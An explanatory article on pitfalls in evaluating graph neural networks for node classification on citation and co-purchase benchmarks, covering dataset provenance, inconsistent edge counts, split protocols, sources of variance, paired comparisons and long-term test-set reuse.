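# Pitfalls in evaluating graph neural networks on citation and co-purchase benchmarks

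## What are the standard benchmarks, and how is a graph neural network scored on them?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. It computes a representation of each node by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. One of the most common GNN tasks is node classification, which means predicting each node's class when only some nodes are labelled. In a citation network, for instance, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, the features record which words a paper contains, and the classes are research topics.

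For about a decade, researchers have compared node classification methods on the same few graphs. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks. Amazon Computers and Amazon Photo link products that are often bought together. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test nodes that a method classifies correctly. Many designs became known for their results on these graphs, so a flaw in the data or scoring affects much of what researchers believe about which designs work.

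### One layer, worked by hand

In a small example, four papers form a chain of citations, A–B–C–D. Each paper has two features, one for the word "neuron" and one for "gene", set to 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not. Paper A is about neural networks and paper D is about genetics. The topics of B and C are unknown, and B contains neither word.

| Paper | Linked to | Features (neuron, gene) | Label | After one propagation step |
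|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | (1, 0) | neural networks | (0.50, 0) |
| B | A, C | (0, 0) | unknown | (0.41, 0.33) |
| C | B, D | (0, 1) | unknown | (0, 0.74) |
| D | C | (0, 1) | genetics | (0, 0.91) |

The last column comes from the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced and which remains the usual point of comparison. One GCN layer replaces the vector $h_i$ of node $i$ with

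$$h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, h_j W\right)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, and $d_i$ is the number of neighbours plus one, because the layer treats every node as linked to itself. The matrix $W$ contains learned weights shared by all nodes, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Dividing by the square root keeps nodes with many links from dominating the rest. The table uses the identity matrix for $W$, so it shows only the propagation. Paper B has $d = 3$ and paper A has $d = 2$, so A's "neuron" reaches B with weight $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41, and C's "gene" reaches B with weight 1/3.

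In matrix form the layer is $H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W)$, with $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$, where $A$ is the table of edges, $I$ adds the self-links and $\tilde{D}$ holds the values $d_i$. Kipf and Welling's standard model stacks two such layers and ends in a softmax, which turns the outputs into class probabilities:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\, W^{(1)}\right)$$

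$X$ is the matrix of input features. Training adjusts the two weight matrices until the probabilities fit the known labels. Unlabelled nodes do not contribute to the training loss, but their features still enter through the sums. With two layers, information travels two links. In the example, a second step brings in paper D and moves B to (0.34, 0.36), slightly closer to genetics, so the network's depth can affect the answer even on a graph of four nodes.

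*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT), which replaces the fixed weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ with a learned one. A small shared network scores each linked pair of nodes based on their features, and a softmax over each node's neighbourhood turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Several copies of this mechanism, called heads, run in parallel, and the layer joins their outputs.

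Two simpler methods use either the features or the edges, but not both. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the feature-only baseline, is an ordinary neural network that receives the features but not the edges. Paper B's features are (0, 0), so the MLP gives it the same prediction as any other paper with neither word. Label propagation ignores the features and spreads the known labels along the edges. In its classic form, each unlabelled node repeatedly takes the average of its neighbours while the labelled nodes stay fixed. The chain settles with B at two thirds neural networks and C at one third.

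Label propagation works only where linked nodes tend to share a class, which is called homophily. It is usually measured as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. *Distilling Graph Geometry* (2026) reports 0.80 for Cora, 0.74 for CiteSeer, 0.80 for PubMed and 0.83 for Amazon Photo, computed on the largest connected part of each graph. If Cora's seven classes were of equal size and its links random, the figure would be about 0.14. A GCN also benefits from homophily, because adding up the features of neighbours strengthens the signal of a class when the neighbours belong to it.

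### The datasets

In the three citation networks, each node is a document and each edge is a citation, treated as undirected. Each document's features are a bag of words, with one column for each word in a fixed vocabulary, ignoring word order. Cora's papers are about machine learning, and its seven classes are topics within that field. CiteSeer's six classes cover several research areas, and PubMed's biomedical papers fall into three classes.

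*Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) added two Amazon graphs and two coauthorship graphs, Coauthor CS and Coauthor Physics, to the customary benchmarks. In the Amazon graphs, nodes are products, edges join products that customers frequently buy together, features are the words of product reviews, and the label is the product category. The Coauthor graphs often appear beside the Amazon graphs. Their nodes are authors, edges join people who have written a paper together, features are keywords from each author's papers, and the label is the author's most active field of study.

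| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Nodes in largest component | Edges in largest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 1,433 | 7 | 2,485 | 5,069 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 3,703 | 6 | 2,110 | 3,668 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 19,717 | 44,324 |
| Amazon Computers | 13,752 | 245,861 | 767 | 10 | 13,381 | 245,778 |
| Amazon Photo | 7,650 | 119,081 | 745 | 8 | 7,487 | 119,043 |
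| Coauthor CS | 18,333 | 81,894 | 6,805 | 15 | 18,333 | 81,894 |
| Coauthor Physics | 34,493 | 247,962 | 8,415 | 5 | 34,493 | 247,962 |

The table counts each linked pair of nodes once. For the citation and Amazon graphs, the full edge counts are half of those in *SCGFM-ART* (2026), a paper on pretraining across graphs, because it counts every edge once in each direction. The Coauthor rows and the last two columns follow Shchur and colleagues. The largest component is the biggest set of nodes connected to one another by paths of edges. Some papers, including Shchur and colleagues', discard everything outside it, which removes more than a third of the nodes in CiteSeer. The graphs also differ a good deal in density, with nodes in the largest component averaging about four neighbours in Cora and about 32 in Amazon Photo.

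### Where the data came from

Cora began as a search engine. McCallum, Nigam and colleagues (1999), in *Building Domain-Specific Search Engines with Machine Learning Techniques*, described a public website that used machine learning to collect computer science papers and file them under a hierarchy of topics. It already held more than 50,000 papers. A longer journal article followed from McCallum, Nigam and colleagues (2000), in *Automating the Construction of Internet Portals with Machine Learning*, and this is the source to which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Learning Indexer*, trace the dataset. (The name is ambiguous. McCallum, in *Data*, also lists a second Cora dataset, for matching citations that refer to the same paper.)

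Qing Lu and Lise Getoor extracted a classification dataset from the collection in 2003. As far as Ma and colleagues could establish, Lu and Getoor were the first to set the task of predicting a paper's category from both its words and its citation links. Prithviraj Sen and others made minor changes in 2008, as did Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016) in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings*. Their method was called Planetoid, and the "Planetoid version" of the three citation networks is the one in general use. Zou, Jia and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* that this version contains duplicated papers in both Cora and CiteSeer.

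CiteSeer comes from the automatic citation index of the same name, which Lee Giles, Kurt Bollacker and Steve Lawrence described in 1998. It too passed from Lu and Getoor to Sen and then to Yang. PubMed comes from 2012 work by Galileo Namata and others on classifying linked documents. Shchur and colleagues cut the Amazon graphs from a much larger co-purchase graph, which Julian McAuley and others had published in 2015 for research on product recommendation. The Coauthor graphs come from the version of the Microsoft Academic Graph released for the 2016 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest.

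Most papers credit all three citation networks to Sen and others (2008), which is wrong for PubMed and incomplete for the other two. The 2008 paper did not introduce PubMed, and citing it alone for the others leaves out McCallum, Giles, and Lu and Getoor. The error dates back at least to the Planetoid paper, and the GCN and GAT papers repeat it. Ma and colleagues use it as an example of how citation errors spread from one methods paper to the next. Readers who want to know how the labels arose, or why a certain document is in the graph, need to consult sources earlier than the 2008 paper.

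Published dataset sizes also disagree, mostly on the number of edges. For Cora, the Planetoid paper by Yang and colleagues gave 5,429 edges, and the GCN and GAT papers copied the figure. *SCGFM-ART*, which takes its counts from the software library PyTorch Geometric, gives 10,556. The library stores every edge once in each direction, so this is 5,278 linked pairs. The difference of 151 probably comes from pairs of papers that cite each other, which count as two citations but only one undirected edge. CiteSeer has 4,732 edges in the Planetoid paper and 9,104 in the library, or 4,552 pairs. PubMed has 44,338 in the paper and 88,648 in the library, or 44,324 pairs.

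Even a single table can mislead if it mixes conventions for counting edges. *Not Just Oversmoothing* (2026) lists 119,081 edges for Amazon Photo, counting each once, and 163,788 for Coauthor CS, counting each twice. Coauthor CS therefore appears to have more edges than Photo, but it has only about 82,000 when each is counted once.

Differences in the number of nodes matter more, because they change which documents a method classifies. CiteSeer has 3,327 nodes in the Planetoid version, 3,312 in *Not Just Oversmoothing*, and 2,110 in its largest component. The version in *DeKoR* (2026), which combines a GNN with a language model and therefore needs the text of the papers, has 3,186. Two accuracies reported on CiteSeer may therefore refer to different sets of papers.

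### Splits and scores

Before training, an experimenter divides the nodes into a training set, whose labels the model learns from, a validation set, for choosing the model's settings, and a test set, for the final score. This division is called the split. In the transductive setting, which is standard on these benchmarks, the features and edges of all nodes are available during training, including those of test nodes, and only the test labels are hidden. The four-paper chain was transductive because B's links were part of the computation from the start. In the inductive setting, the model must classify nodes that were absent during training. In the GAT paper, for example, a model trains on 20 protein networks and is tested on two new ones.

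The transductive rule suits an archive that already holds every document and lacks only some of the labels. Because it does not suit a stream of new papers, Yang and colleagues proposed a separate inductive version of their method for nodes that arrive later.

For the citation networks, Yang and colleagues drew 20 nodes per class at random as labelled data and 1,000 nodes as test data, and left the rest unlabelled. They tuned most settings on a second split, drawn with a different random seed. Kipf and Welling kept the original split and added a validation set of 500 labelled nodes. The result is called the Planetoid split or the public split.

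| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test | Remaining nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,068 |
| CiteSeer | 120 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,707 |
| PubMed | 60 | 500 | 1,000 | 18,157 |

The remaining nodes belong to none of the three sets, but their features and edges are used in training. On PubMed, the training labels cover 0.3% of the nodes. The validation set is several times larger than the training set on all three graphs. Classifying one more test node correctly changes accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

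A typical score comes about as follows. Kipf and Welling chose the number of hidden units, the dropout rate (the share of values set to zero at random during training, to limit overfitting) and the penalty on large weights by validation accuracy on Cora, then reused the same values for CiteSeer and PubMed. Each training run lasted at most 200 passes over the graph and stopped early if the loss on the validation nodes had not fallen for ten passes in a row. They ran the procedure 100 times from different random starting weights and reported the mean test accuracy. Their comparison included the two simple baselines and the better of the Planetoid variants for each graph:

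| Method | Data used | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | features | 55.1 | 46.5 | 71.4 |
| Label propagation | edges | 68.0 | 45.3 | 63.0 |
| Planetoid, best variant | features and edges | 75.7 | 64.7 | 77.2 |
| GCN | features and edges | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |

The MLP here is the GCN without the propagation matrix, so the difference in accuracy between the two measures what the edges contribute under this procedure. That difference is 26 points on Cora, 24 on CiteSeer and fewer than eight on PubMed. Kipf and Welling took the label propagation and Planetoid accuracies from the 2016 Planetoid paper, though they also ran Planetoid on their own hardware to compare training times.

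Under the low-label protocol, a model trains on about 20 labelled nodes per class. Shchur and colleagues extended this protocol to the Amazon and Coauthor graphs, using 20 training and 30 validation nodes per class and testing on the rest. They averaged results over 100 random splits because the ranking of models can change from one split to another. Under the high-label protocol, a model trains on roughly half of all nodes or more. In an early example, in the appendix to the GCN paper, Kipf and Welling tested deeper networks by five-fold cross-validation, dividing the nodes into fifths and testing on each fifth in turn after training on the other four. On Cora, this gives about 2,166 training labels instead of 140.

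Some papers mix protocols. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio, 2026) uses the Planetoid split for the citation networks, but for the Amazon graphs and Coauthor CS it uses a fixed split with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. This gives Amazon Photo about 765 training labels, compared with 160 under Shchur and colleagues' protocol. The same dataset can therefore be an easier or harder task depending on the split, so accuracies are comparable only when the protocol is the same.

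### Why these graphs, and why still

Researchers kept using this setup largely because it was convenient. The graphs are small enough for a model to process whole at every training step. On a single graphics processor, the 2016 GCN trained in four seconds on Cora and 38 seconds on PubMed. A fixed split also let researchers copy earlier results into their own tables, as Kipf and Welling did with the Planetoid numbers, and each paper that did so gave later researchers more reason to keep the setup. Software libraries then made the data available in a line of code. Shchur and colleagues observed in 2018 that researchers replicated earlier experimental settings because they perceived them as standard, and that a number of models had been tested only on the Planetoid splits of the three citation networks.

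Researchers have since added larger graphs but still use these. In November 2026, Copetti and colleagues used six of the seven graphs above to test whether pretraining a GNN without labels improves on fixed, unlearned propagation. *SCGFM-ART*, from September, uses Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and the two Amazon graphs to pretrain and evaluate a "foundation model" meant to serve many kinds of graph. *GNN-CB* (2026), a set of competition tasks for people and language models, includes Cora with its usual split of 140, 500 and 1,000 nodes, and adds random noise to the features to make the task harder. Researchers also use the citation networks for work other than classification. *A Sparse Low-Rank Biclique Decomposition for Graphs* (Vialle, Gerasimov and colleagues, 2026) uses all three to time a method for compressing graphs and speeding up the matrix multiplications on which GNNs depend.

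## Does the choice of split decide which model wins?

The choice of split can decide which model wins when the leading models are within a point or two of each other, as they usually are on these graphs. The main evidence comes from a 2018 study by Shchur and colleagues, who trained the same models on many splits of the same data and checked whether the ranking stayed the same.

### The 2018 comparison

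The study covered four architectures: the GCN, the GAT, MoNet and GraphSAGE. MoNet generalises the GCN by learning how to weight neighbours. GraphSAGE, designed for nodes that were absent during training, combines neighbours by a mean or by pooling. The datasets were the seven graphs described above and Cora-Full, an extended Cora with 67 classes. For each dataset, the researchers drew 100 random splits and trained every model on each split from 20 sets of random starting weights, for a total of 2,000 runs per model and dataset.

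The original papers trained these models very differently. The GCN stopped after at most 200 passes over the data, the GAT could run for 100,000, and MoNet and GraphSAGE had no early stopping, so a new model could win because of its training schedule. Shchur and colleagues used the same optimiser, weight initialisation method and stopping rule for every model. They ended training when the validation loss had not improved for 50 passes, then restored the weights from the best pass. They searched a shared grid of up to 980 combinations of layer width, learning rate, dropout and weight penalty, with one extra dropout rate to tune for the GAT. For each model, they chose the combination with the best average accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer and used it on all eight datasets.

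| Dataset | GCN | GAT | MoNet | GraphSAGE (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5 ± 1.3 | 81.8 ± 1.3 | 81.3 ± 1.3 | 79.2 ± 7.7 |
| CiteSeer | 71.9 ± 1.9 | 71.4 ± 1.9 | 71.2 ± 2.0 | 71.6 ± 1.9 |
| PubMed | 77.8 ± 2.9 | 78.7 ± 2.3 | 78.6 ± 2.3 | 77.4 ± 2.2 |
| Cora-Full | 62.2 ± 0.6 | 51.9 ± 1.5 | 59.8 ± 0.8 | 58.6 ± 1.6 |
| Coauthor CS | 91.1 ± 0.5 | 90.5 ± 0.6 | 90.8 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 2.8 |
| Coauthor Physics | 92.8 ± 1.0 | 92.5 ± 0.9 | 92.5 ± 0.9 | 93.0 ± 0.8 |
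| Amazon Computers | 82.6 ± 2.4 | 78.0 ± 19.0 | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 82.4 ± 1.8 |
| Amazon Photo | 91.2 ± 1.2 | 85.7 ± 20.3 | 91.2 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 1.3 |

The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation. Each of the four models comes first somewhere, and on most of the datasets the gaps at the top are under one point. To combine the datasets, Shchur and colleagues expressed each accuracy as a percentage of the best model's accuracy on the same split. The GCN, the simplest of the four, averaged 99.4%, against 99.0% for MoNet, 98.3% for GraphSAGE with the mean and 95.9% for the GAT. The GCN's overall lead over the GAT owes a lot to Cora-Full and the Amazon graphs, where the models ran with settings chosen elsewhere. (That may also be why the feature-only MLP managed only 44.9% on Amazon Computers.)

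In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran four models on the Planetoid split and on one other random split with the same numbers of training, validation and test nodes.

| Model | Cora: Planetoid | Cora: other | CiteSeer: Planetoid | CiteSeer: other | PubMed: Planetoid | PubMed: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
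| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE (max pooling) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On Cora, the GAT scores 0.9 points higher than the GCN on the Planetoid split but 1.1 points lower on the other split. The same reversal occurs on CiteSeer. On PubMed, the GCN falls from first place to a tie for last, and its accuracy drops by 9.5 points even though the model and graph are the same.

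The GAT still beats the GCN on average over random Cora splits, by 0.3 points in the 2018 study and by 0.6 in *GMNN* (2019). Fey and Lenssen (2019), in *Fast Graph Representation Learning with PyTorch Geometric*, measured a lead of 1.6 points over 100 random splits. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Capsule Network-based Model for Learning Node Embeddings*, reported 2.1 over ten, though they tuned the GAT themselves and copied the GCN's score from an earlier paper. Comparing models on a single split can therefore give the wrong ranking. Averaging over splits makes the ranking more stable, but the size of the lead still depends heavily on how each group trained its models.

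### A mean that describes no run

On Amazon Photo, the GAT's median run was very close to those of the other GNNs, but in 138 of its 2,000 runs (6.9%), training failed and accuracy ended below 40%. Because of these failures, its overall result of 85.7 ± 20.3 makes the model look somewhat worse than the rest and erratic.

The scores can be roughly reconstructed from the published mean and standard deviation. If the runs form two tight clusters a distance $\Delta$ apart, with a share $q = 0.069$ in the lower one, the standard deviation is about $\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Setting this to 20.3 gives a distance of about 80 points, which puts the successful runs near 91% and the failed ones near 11%. The successful runs therefore match the GCN's 91.2%, and hardly any run can have scored close to the mean of 85.7%. One standard deviation above the mean would be 106%, which is impossible. Shchur and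 colleagues warn in a footnote that standard deviations represent these scores poorly, and they supply box plots. The median and the failure rate are useful to someone who can retrain after an obvious failure.

### Sampling error on 1,000 test papers

Even one trained model on one split has an uncertain score, because its test papers are only a sample. If a model classifies each paper correctly with probability $p$, the standard error of its accuracy on $n$ papers is

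$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.815 \times 0.185}{1000}} \approx 0.012$$

for the GCN's familiar 81.5% on Cora. That is 1.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 79.1 to 83.9.

The formula assumes that papers are independent. Linked papers share neighbours, so a GNN will tend to get them right or wrong together, which makes the true standard error larger than the formula gives. But the formula also treats Cora as a sample from an endless supply of papers. The test set already covers nearly half of the 2,068 Cora papers outside the training and validation sets, so the standard error falls to 0.9 points if we only want to know how the model does on those papers.

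Published gains are often no bigger than this. On random splits, *GMNN*'s new model beat the GAT by 1.0 point on Cora and 1.5 on CiteSeer. In Fey and Lenssen's runs on the Planetoid split of Cora, the top three designs scored 83.3, 83.1 and 82.8, so first and third place differ by five test papers.

### Separating the sources of variance

A model's reported accuracy varies with which nodes are in the test set, which nodes supply the training and validation labels, and which random weights the model starts from. Repeated runs on a fixed split measure only the variation from the starting weights. For example, *Graph Random Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (2020) reports 100 trials with 100 random seeds, all on the standard splits of the citation graphs. In Fey and Lenssen's experiments, the standard deviation of the GCN's accuracy on PubMed rose from 0.6 points on the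 fixed split to 2.4 points on random splits.

The symbol ± can also stand for different quantities. Kipf and Welling tested on ten random splits in 2016 and reported 80.1 ± 0.5 for Cora, where 0.5 is the standard error of the mean. The standard deviation between splits is about 1.6 points, $\sqrt{10}$ times as large, which agrees with the later studies.

On PubMed, the spread in the GCN's results can be roughly broken down by source. Under the 2018 protocol, the test set is everything except 60 training and 90 validation nodes, so any two splits share over 99% of their test nodes and test sampling contributes very little. The standard deviation over all runs was 2.9 points. On two single splits, where only the starting weights varied, it was 0.5 and 1.0. Subtracting the variance due to starting weights from the total leaves a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so most of the spread comes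 from the choice of which few dozen papers have labels.

If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation due to the split and $\sigma_w$ that due to the weights, the mean over $S$ splits with $R$ runs on each has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{SR}}$$

On PubMed, accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.8 points across splits and 0.8 across initial weights. The uncertainty in the mean is therefore 2.8 points after 100 runs on a single split, and extra seeds on that split barely reduce it. Spreading the same 100 runs over ten splits reduces it to 0.9, and over 100 splits to 0.3. *Distilling Graph Geometry* and several other papers from 2026 use ten splits, which is much better than one but still too few to detect a half-point gap on PubMed without pairing the models' results by split.

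The split matters most when labels are scarce. *Bayesian Graph Convolutional Neural Networks using Node Copying* (2019) reports that ChebyNet, a forerunner of the GCN, scored 61.7 ± 6.8 on random Cora splits with five training labels per class, 72.5 ± 3.4 with ten and 78.8 ± 1.6 with twenty.

With many labels, the seed matters more relative to the split. *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) compares the two sources of variation on five larger graphs. Depending on the graph, the standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.50 points between seeds on a fixed split, and 0.56 to 1.00 points between single runs on different splits. The paper concludes that the split is the dominant source, but the variation between single runs on different splits also includes the effect of the seed. On the minesweeper graph, removing that effect lowers the standard deviation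 due to the split from 0.68 to about 0.46 points, slightly less than the 0.50 due to the seed. On graphs like that, it is worth running several seeds per split.

### What makes one split easier than another

Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, traced part of the variation to homophily. Some random test sets have higher homophily than others, which makes them easier for most GNNs. The researchers trained APPNP, described below, on 200 random folds of Cora. The average homophily of the test nodes accounted for 29% of the variance in accuracy, and accuracy was about 0.7 points higher on a fold with one percentage point more homophily. Homophily accounted for 18% of the variance for the GCN on CiteSeer, but only 4% for another model on Amazon Photo.

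They then compared random folds, folds balanced by class, and folds balanced by both class and homophily. They tested seven architectures on 15 datasets, and the best architecture changed with the splitting method on eight of them. Several of these changes were between models that were practically tied. On PubMed, for instance, GPR-GNN beat H2GCN by 89.04 to 89.03 with random folds, while H2GCN beat GPR-GNN by 89.03 to 88.92 with class-balanced folds. When margins are this small, almost any change in procedure can change which model ranks first.

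### Paired comparisons

When two models are tested on the same $n$ nodes, the difference between their accuracies is less uncertain than the uncertainty in each score would suggest. Nodes that both models classify correctly, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. If model A alone is right on $b$ nodes and model B alone on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

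Suppose that A leads by one point on 1,000 papers because $b = 45$ and $c = 35$. The standard error of the difference is 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 if the scores came from separate test sets. An exact McNemar's test on the 80 papers that only one model classifies correctly gives a p-value of about 0.3, so luck could easily explain the lead. With $b = 15$ and $c = 5$, the lead is again one point, but the p-value is 0.04. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from a table of accuracies and would need the predictions for each node.

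The same idea works across splits. For every split $s$, one takes the difference $d_s$ between the two models' accuracies on that split and then studies the differences. This removes whatever makes a split easy or hard for both. Nguyen and colleagues published accuracies for each split when they compared two rules for an internal step of their model. These are their validation accuracies on Cora, with the step repeated seven times:

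| Split | New rule | Old rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 79.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 79.96 | 79.16 | 0.80 |

Each column varies by more than three points, and someone who saw only the two means and standard deviations would put the standard error of the difference at 0.55. That makes a gap of 0.80 unconvincing. The differences themselves vary much less, and their standard error is 0.15. The new rule also wins on all ten splits. (The advantage is specific to this setting: with three repetitions instead of seven, the two rules were level.)

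Paired comparisons can also show that a result is weak. *Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe* (2026) reports paired differences between its method and the strongest baseline on ten random splits. On Amazon Photo, the method wins on six splits with a mean gain of 0.39 points, but single splits range from a loss of 3.89 to a gain of 3.64. If each win were decided by a fair coin, a count at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about three times in four. On Amazon Computers, the mean gain is larger, at 1.87 points with seven wins, but a count at least that lopsided would still occur by chance about one time in three.

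The unit of comparison also matters. In their 2026 test of pretraining, Copetti and colleagues averaged over seeds within each split before comparing splits, so that they did not count extra seeds as extra draws of labels. On Coauthor CS, they found the difference between pretrained GNNs and fixed propagation was close to zero and changed sign from split to split.

### An early remedy

Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, put most of these precautions into practice in the same year as the Shchur study. (Klicpera now publishes as Gasteiger.) Their paper introduced APPNP, which first predicts each node's class from its own features and then spreads the predictions along the edges:

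$$Z^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\hat{A}Z^{(k)} + \alpha H$$

$H$ contains the initial predictions, and $\alpha$, usually 0.1, is the share of them that the model mixes back in at every step. This lets information travel ten links without losing what is specific to each node.

To evaluate it, they set aside a test set for each graph and used it only once, for the final scores. From the remaining "visible" nodes they drew 20 random splits for the final evaluation, separate from those for tuning, and trained each model from five sets of starting weights on each split. All models had the same splits and stopping rule, and they tuned each model by grid search. They computed 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping (resampling the observed results many times) and ran paired t-tests.

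| Model | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed | Coauthor CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, original settings | 73.51 ± 0.48 | 82.30 ± 0.34 | 77.65 ± 0.40 | 91.65 ± 0.09 |
| GCN, tuned | 75.40 ± 0.30 | 83.41 ± 0.39 | 78.68 ± 0.38 | 92.10 ± 0.08 |
| GAT | 75.39 ± 0.27 | 84.37 ± 0.24 | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 91.22 ± 0.07 |
| APPNP | 75.73 ± 0.30 | 85.09 ± 0.25 | 79.73 ± 0.31 | 93.27 ± 0.08 |

Cora-ML is a different extract of the Cora collection, so its column is not comparable with other Cora results. Klicpera and colleagues concluded that the advantages of several recent models over the GCN "practically vanish" under these conditions, while APPNP's advantage remained significant on all four graphs.

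On CiteSeer, APPNP leads the tuned GCN by 0.33 points. The confidence intervals overlap, but the paired test gives a p-value of 0.018. This is evidence that the lead would recur with other training labels and starting weights, but the test does not account for the choice of test papers. Every run uses the same 610 test papers, and the lead amounts to only two of them on average, so the GCN might do better on a different 610. This is much less of a concern on PubMed, where the test set has over 18,000 papers and the lead is 1.05 points.

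### Reusing one test set for years

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy if the model was chosen without using it. The Planetoid test sets have been public since 2016, and researchers have decided which ideas to publish, copy and extend partly by their test scores. This can favour models that happen to do well on the 1,000 papers in each test set, even if nobody trains on the test labels.

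Suppose 20 variants of a model are equally accurate, and any two of them disagree on 80 of the 1,000 test papers, with one right and the other wrong. Each variant's score then varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, on top of the chance variation they all share. The best of the 20 will score about 1.2 points above their average. If researchers publish only that one, it will look like a typical advance, and the next group will build on it.

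Shchur and colleagues argued that testing on a single split favours "the model that overfits the most". Delarue, Bonald and Viard (2024), in *Graph as a Feature*, likewise warn of overfitting when researchers reuse the same training nodes. Both make the argument without measuring the effect. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Fey and Lenssen, who ran six models 100 times on the Planetoid split and once on each of 100 random splits. All six did worse on the random splits:

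| Model | Year | Drop on Cora | Drop on CiteSeer | Drop on PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChebyNet | 2016 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| GCN | 2016 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| GAT | 2017 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| APPNP | 2018 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| SGC | 2019 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| ARMA | 2019 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The Planetoid splits may be easier than average, which would explain these losses at least as well as overfitting does. If years of selecting models on these splits were responsible, newer models should lose more than older ones, and they do not. ChebyNet, which predates the splits' popularity, loses the most on average. APPNP loses the least, perhaps because it was developed on different splits, but the GAT loses almost as little. The six models also rank in the same order on both kinds of split on Cora. On CiteSeer, ARMA falls from first to third and the GAT rises from fifth to second.

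So the evidence that reuse does harm is weak, at least up to 2019, and it does not cover models from the following seven years. A more direct check would use the 1,068 Cora papers that the Planetoid split leaves out of all three sets, since their labels are known. A model that was selected because it suits the official test papers should do worse on these, with no change to its training. Fey and Lenssen's design cannot separate the two explanations because it changes the training labels and the test papers together.

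### More labels for tuning than for training

The Planetoid split of Cora has 140 training labels and 500 validation labels. Kipf and Welling did not train on the validation labels, but those labels still determine a model's settings and when training stops, so the "140-label" task uses 640 labels.

The large validation set lets researchers tune settings finely. With 500 papers, a validation accuracy near 81.5% has a standard error of 1.7 points, and comparisons between settings are more precise because they are paired. Someone with only 140 labels would have to hold some back for validation and could not distinguish between hundreds of configurations. This split therefore favours methods with many adjustable settings and hides how many labels it takes to tune them. Someone with 640 labelled papers would probably train on most of them. Shchur and colleagues' protocol reduces the imbalance,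 but its 210 validation labels on Cora still outnumber the training labels.

### Results from different protocols in one table

The largest distortion related to splits needs no statistics. Zou and colleagues list GCN results under both the low-label protocol and one that trains on every node outside the validation and test sets:

| Dataset | Labels (low) | GCN accuracy | Labels (high) | GCN accuracy |
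|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 81.5 | 1,208 | 86.4 |
| CiteSeer | 120 | 70.3 | 1,827 | 77.4 |
| PubMed | 60 | 79.0 | 18,217 | 88.0 |

The extra labels raise the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 4.9 points, several times the typical gain from a new architecture. If a new model scored 85.0 with 1,208 labels and was compared with the GCN's well-known 81.5, it would appear to lead by 3.5 points. But the GCN scores 86.4 with the same number of labels, so the new model would actually be 1.4 points behind.

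Results from different splits are easy to confuse because the datasets share names and the splits often lack clear names. *Training Graph Neural Networks by Graphon Estimation* (2021) uses three splits of the citation graphs, called "public", "complete" and "full". By the paper's definitions, "complete" and "full" both have 1,708 training nodes on Cora. *Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) avoids the problem by reporting results for the fixed split, random splits and larger training sets in separate tables.

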